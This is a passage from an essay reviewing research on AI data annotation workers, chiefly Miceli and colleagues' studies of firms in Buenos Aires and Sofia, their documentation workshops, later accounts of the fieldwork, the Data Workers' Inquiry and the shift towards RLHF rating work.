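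Miceli and colleagues propose "reflexivity" as the basis for better documentation. They take the term from Bourdieu, who wanted researchers to examine how their social position, the habits of their discipline and their belief in their own detachment shape their work. For a dataset of faces, this would mean asking why a refugee finds it hard to question an engineer's instructions, why engineers think a photograph can show a person's race, and why people call the resulting data "raw".

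Clients, who have the most power to order such a record, often have the least reason to want one. The 2021 paper suggests some incentives, such as protecting annotation firms in disputes and helping clients trace the cause of a public scandal. Regulation could also help, but Miceli and colleagues warn that companies might treat a legal duty to document as just another form to fill in.

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) make the case more generally in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, a commentary whose title refers to directing research at those who hold power. They argue that talk of "bias" leaves out the historical inequalities and working conditions behind a dataset. They use the research on data work to show how market pressure on workers affects the data, and they want documentation to cover these conditions too.

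### What the firms did with the advice

After the 2019 visits, the researchers sent each firm a report. They told the Buenos Aires firm that its scoreboards contradicted its aim of helping workers develop, and suggested using documentation to explain each project's background. A co-founder agreed, and by September 2020 the firm had put Nati in charge of a new system built around "Wikis", shared documents describing a project's processes, tools and best practices.

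Some clients liked the Wikis so much that they began adding to them and requesting more, which gave team leaders far more to write. One team leader, Sole, asked "who am I doing this for?" and said that the focus was on what the client wanted. Miceli and colleagues proposed workshops to return attention to the workers' needs.

The Sofia firm introduced a machine learning course for its workers that included some ethics, and drafted three templates for defining a project's scope, describing the dataset and reviewing problems afterwards. From 2021 it also sent projects to partner organisations in Syria and Iraq, and by November workers in Syria were doing 90% of them, so most of the annotators at its workshops were not the refugees Miceli had met in Sofia.

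The researchers held five workshops over Zoom in 2021 and paid participants €15 an hour.

| | Buenos Aires firm | Sofia firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 and 28 October | 3, 5 and 8 November |
| Length | Two hours each | 90 minutes, three hours and two hours |
| Annotators | 13 | 13 in Syria |
| Clients | None; management declined | Three researchers from a Nordic university |
| Session without managers | None; management declined | Third day |

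The project also included 33 interviews, some from 2019. The interviewees included six clients of the two firms, which partly filled a gap in the 2020 study.

### What the workers asked for

The Buenos Aires workshops began with the Wiki for the identity-document project. Managers thought workers could use the Wikis to find out which skills to learn. The workers replied that not everyone had access, and some had not known they could look at other projects. They asked management to trust them with the full documents, but the managers said clients often wanted the information restricted.

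The workers also proposed a glossary, a history of changes, more pictures and less text. They were especially interested in clients' expectations and quality standards, because these affected their performance reviews. So they, too, wanted documentation partly to learn what the client wanted, which was sensible as long as the firm evaluated them on this.

In the workshops with Syrian annotators, the clients were developing a system to detect people falling into the water at a harbour. In one exercise, the clients played the part of annotators and wrote down what they would need to know, which included labels, difficult cases and how precise the outlines should be. The annotators then added what the clients had missed. They wanted to know how much they would earn and the ethical implications of the data, including possible harm to the people shown and to annotators who had to look at violent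 material. They also suggested that clients should promise in writing not to use the data for harmful purposes.

Anna had never heard the refugees in Sofia ask about categories such as race and gender. Two years later, annotators working for the same firm had clear questions about the purpose of their work when invited to ask. This bears on the argument about naturalization, because it shows that a lack of questions in an ordinary working day is weak evidence that workers have none. It does not prove that the workers in Sofia had been hiding their doubts, since the later annotators were different people and the exercise encouraged such questions.

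On the third day, without managers or clients present, the Syrian workers mainly wanted to talk about earning a living wage. Management divided the client's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, and workers had no say in the team's size. They also had to share accounts and record their output in a spreadsheet that all of them could see and change. They wanted the documentation to state what a project paid but keep individual earnings private.

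The researchers afterwards helped to arrange a dialogue between these workers and the Sofia firm's management. Miceli and colleagues don't report whether pay changed.

There was no comparable discussion in Buenos Aires, where management refused a workers-only session, citing scheduling. Pay may have been less urgent there because workers had fixed salaries, but four managers were also listening. The firm had negotiated how many workers could attend, and which ones. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that they had to balance criticism of the firms against the risk of losing access to them.

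They drew five recommendations from the workshops. Documentation should be a joint effort, carry workers' feedback to clients, change as the project changes, fit into normal work and suit the needs of different users. It should cover practical details such as who the client is, what the data is for, how difficult the task is and how much it pays each worker. It should also preserve disagreements, so that later readers can see which labels were disputed.

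These recommendations reflect what the workers said they needed, but the study did not measure whether better records led to better labels, higher pay or more objections reaching clients. Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) write in *Reimagining Data Work* that few empirical studies examine how to put alternative principles for data work into practice. In their own workshops, journalists and activists annotated news about gender-related violence together. The researchers found that the workshops encouraged dialogue and challenged hierarchies of knowledge. However, people who take part because they care about the subject are in a very different position from employees whose managers are on the call.

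## What Miceli later made of the fieldwork, 2024 to 2026

### Fatma and the satellite images

Some workers at the Sofia firm labelled cars and faces while others labelled satellite images. Miceli described the satellite project in April 2024, in her essay about Fatma, the young woman from Aleppo whom the firm had recruited at a refugee camp.

Fatma had left Syria at 17. Her parents paid smugglers about €9,000 to get the family of seven to Finland, but after six months Finland deported them to Bulgaria, where officials had first taken their fingerprints. In 2019 she was doing semantic segmentation, separating trees from bushes, and cars from people, roads and buildings. A woman at the client's company checked the work unusually fast because, Fatma's manager said, she knew "the images and the ground".

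Miceli asked Fatma whether the pictures could be of Syria. Fatma thought the architecture and the vehicles looked familiar, but neither of them could be certain. Still looking at the screen, Fatma whispered, "I hope this isn't for weapons."

The manager told Miceli that she had rejected projects to train AI for weapons because the firm worked with "conflict-affected people", and that she also meant the refusal as a kind of boycott. She also told Miceli that the satellite images were for a central European company that developed autopilot systems for air transport. Miceli found the same description on the company's website, which also listed drones as a use of its technology and surveillance as one use of the drones.

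The manager's account and the website are compatible, since a model that recognises roads and buildings from above could help steer either a passenger aircraft or a drone. The firm's policy doesn't settle the matter, because it covered weapons but not surveillance and could only work if clients were open about their plans. Like most annotators there in 2019, Fatma had little information except the pictures.

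### How the story changed

Later in 2024, Miceli told the journalist Ingo Dachwitz, in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, that Syrian refugees had labelled images of what they suspected was their own region "to be used for surveillance drones". She now stated the drone use as fact, though the location was still a suspicion.

In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli wrote that she had met Syrian refugees in Bulgaria "labeling satellite imagery for drones and swarm technologies", and that the machines they trained now "patrol the skies over their own hometowns".

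That account is almost certainly from 1 May 2025. Miceli writes that she announced her new project exactly a year earlier, on May Day, and she had only a rough idea for it in mid-2023, so 2025 is the earliest possible year. It can't be later, because she and her co-authors cite the account in a paper and say they consulted it on 7 August 2025.

Much of the passage goes beyond the evidence in the 2024 essay. Drones are a reasonable guess, because the client's website listed them, but Miceli had no evidence that Fatma's images went into a drone product. The essay mentioned swarms only as a general trend in military technology, without connecting them to the client. Miceli also gave no evidence that the client's systems were flying over Syria, and she could not establish that the pictures showed Syria. The later account omits the firm's refusal of weapons work.

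Miceli may have learned more about the client since 2019, and confidentiality could prevent her from explaining how, but she cites no new evidence. The edited version of her essay came out in March 2025, less than two months before the later account, and still includes the line that neither she nor Fatma could be certain.

The edited 2025 republication also leaves out the client's quality checker. In the original, Miceli wondered whether the checker was herself a refugee, whose displacement the company was using as expertise. Without the checker, the same thought now seems to be about Fatma. Miceli had already gone from wondering to stating in the interview with Dachwitz, where she said the case shows how companies use workers' experience in this way. The client may have valued the Syrians' local knowledge, but the essay doesn't show that the client chose them for that reason.

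Her later remarks about Buenos Aires are also less exact than her papers. She told Dachwitz that clients pay most data workers by the task and that these workers have no labour rights or protection. She gave $1.70 an hour in Argentina as an example of their pay, but that was the wage at the Buenos Aires firm, where workers had salaries, contracts and benefits. She also said that the clients in all her earlier studies were in the United States and the European Union, but this firm worked mainly for local and regional corporations.

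In the 2025 account, the young people in Buenos Aires dream of "better futures that the work would never deliver". Nati had told the researchers the opposite about her own job. Miceli has not published a follow-up on what became of the others, and she does not appear to have written about either firm in 2026. The papers are a better source for facts about the firms than the interviews and personal essays.

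### Miceli's criticism of her own research

In her 2025 account, Miceli mainly explains why she changed her way of working. She had published papers, given talks and won awards, but came to feel that something was wrong. "I built a career on those data workers' stories," she writes, and asks what the workers got in return. Her research had not changed their working conditions.

The published record mostly supports her. Her visits and workshops did lead to some changes at both firms, but there is no evidence that they raised anyone's pay.

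Her answer was the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers study their own workplaces. She developed it with four others, including Adio Dinika, who researches platform labour in Africa, and Krystal Kauffman, a data worker and organiser. The name comes from a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions.

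*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which the organisers hire data workers as "community researchers" for 50 to 70 hours over two to three months. They pay each person €35 an hour, for a total of €1,750 to €2,450. That hourly rate is what an entry-level researcher earns at a German university, and more than twice what Miceli's team paid workshop participants in 2021.

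Community researchers choose their own questions. They get training in research methods, an adviser from the organising team and a budget to pay interviewees and illustrators. They interview their colleagues, decide on a format and keep authorship of the result. Lawyers in the relevant country check each piece before publication, and the researchers decide whether to use their names.

Three content moderators in Germany, for instance, adapted Marx's questions and made a podcast about their employer, the outsourcing company Telus Digital. They had signed strict non-disclosure agreements but wanted to name the company. They spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. The producers also distorted their voices. Miceli later read out their demands at a hearing in the European Parliament.

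Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator in Nairobi, wrote a zine about migrant women at the outsourcing company Sama. While interviewing them, she learned that some former colleagues were stranded in Kenya without money. She and the organisers set up a fund that paid for eleven women to go home. The fund was a much more direct benefit than anything known to have come from the 2019 fieldwork.

### Output and limits

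By May 2025 the project had published 16 pieces. Miceli and colleagues count 25 workers and 21 works for 2023 to 2025, including comics, reports, podcasts and films. The workers came from ten countries, none of them Argentina or Bulgaria.

The closest match to the Sofia fieldwork is Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon, which the Data Workers' Inquiry lists on its website. Its title, "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks", is a worker's remark and fits Miceli and Posada's argument that people obey because they have few alternatives.

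Miceli writes that the project didn't change the conditions of most data workers, and that the solidarity it offered "felt thin". Every edit she suggested felt to her like a small betrayal, because it could make a text clearer but less the author's own. Ranta found it retraumatising to revisit stories of sexual violence, and Miceli regrets not bringing in a therapist sooner.

The method paper describes further difficulties. One community researcher supported neoliberal economic policies, and the organisers asked whether they had assumed that workers would share their Marxist outlook. Academics sometimes asked what the organisers had contributed if the workers were the authors. The workers also took much greater risks by speaking publicly than the organisers did.

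The inquiries have another limit as evidence. The Data Workers' Inquiry recruits only people who already belong to unions, works councils or similar groups, according to its *Our Methodology*. This makes sense for safety, since these workers know the risks and have people to turn to, but it also selects workers who are unusually ready to object. In Sofia the founder had proposed the interviewees, which probably favored workers who were less ready to object. The inquiries can show in detail what goes wrong at a workplace, but they can't show how many ordinary annotators take a client's labels for granted.

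### Other data workers in Argentina

The Buenos Aires firm was unusual in employing its annotators. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, studied people who do similar tasks through online platforms. They posted a questionnaire of more than 100 questions as a paid task on Microworkers, and in the Spanish-speaking countries they also used Clickworker. They interviewed 15 of the Argentine participants.

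| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from it | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

The Argentines were mostly young men, and half had a job or business outside the platforms. Two thirds had done ten tasks or fewer in the previous month. Their average earnings of $83 were a little under half the 2022 legal minimum wage, which was worth $174 at the unofficial exchange rate. But a third of respondents earned almost nothing, and a few earned much more.

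Many wanted the work because it paid in dollars. Argentina restricted the purchase of foreign currency, and in 2022 a dollar was worth about twice as many pesos on the parallel market as at the official rate. More than half of the respondents saved what they earned. In 2019, the annotators at the Buenos Aires firm had a steadier income, but they were paid in pesos.

Tubaro and colleagues surveyed a different group from the firm's recruits, so their results don't test Miceli's findings at the firm. Unlike the recruits, most of their respondents were topping up another income, and many had a degree. Tubaro and colleagues also can't say how typical their respondents are, since nobody knows the full population of platform workers.

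Still, the survey shows that economic dependence varies greatly among people doing the same kind of task. The figures for Venezuela support Miceli and Posada's picture of workers who can't afford to lose an account, though most of the Argentines probably could. Comparing how the two groups respond to a dubious instruction would help separate the effects of dependence from those of belief, but the researchers did not ask about that.

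### From labelling images to judging chatbots

The work has also changed since 2019. Many data workers now judge text that a language model has written. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a 2026 paper, describes the main technique, reinforcement learning with human feedback. The workers, whom the paper calls "annotators", rank several answers to the same prompt. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model that predicts how people would score an answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

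It is hard to say how far annotation has moved in this direction. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is based on more than 50 interviews, nearly all with people who were writing prompts or evaluating answers. But the researchers had looked for contractors of Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and its competitors, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common this work is across the industry. Image labelling also continues. The research organisation SOMO cites a 2025 investigation of workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars and reported earning less than the minimum wage.

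Language models have also taken over some of the simpler labelling. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes models doing tasks that once needed large crowds, while experts handle the difficult cases. AFP (2025) reported a growing need for people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages, although most labellers still lived in low-wage countries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees doing this work.

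Several findings from 2019 seem to carry over. Annotators still often don't know what their work is for. Julián Posada, Miceli's co-author in 2022, found this among most of the Venezuelan workers he studied for a new book, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), though his fieldwork dates from the pandemic. Workers also still try to guess what clients want. The Venezuelans whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed looked up clients to understand their expectations, much as the Buenos Aires team had tried to anticipate what the petrol station's owner would prefer. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among data workers' problems.

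Close monitoring also extends beyond image labelling. Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, describes a report alleging that Outlier underpays its workers, tracks them and passes on their data without consent. The Data Workers' Inquiry has also covered this part of the industry, in a 2026 comic by two anonymous AI trainers in France who work through Outlier.

Naturalization is untested in the newer work. Someone who ranks two chatbot answers doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, as workers did with the faces in Sofia, and may have more room for personal judgement, unless detailed guidelines settle most cases in advance. A chemist checking an answer about chemistry may know more than the client, and so have less reason to think the client's view "makes more sense". Such a worker could still follow a bad instruction for fear of losing the job.

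It is also unclear what has happened to impact sourcing. The two firms relied on tasks that newcomers could learn fairly quickly, which are the tasks most exposed to automation. If clients increasingly want workers with advanced degrees, firms like these will find it harder to offer a first desk job to someone like Nati or Fatma. Much of the newer research can't show whether this is happening, because it covers platform workers. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), for example, acknowledges that companies and call centres hire some data workers but studies those on platforms.
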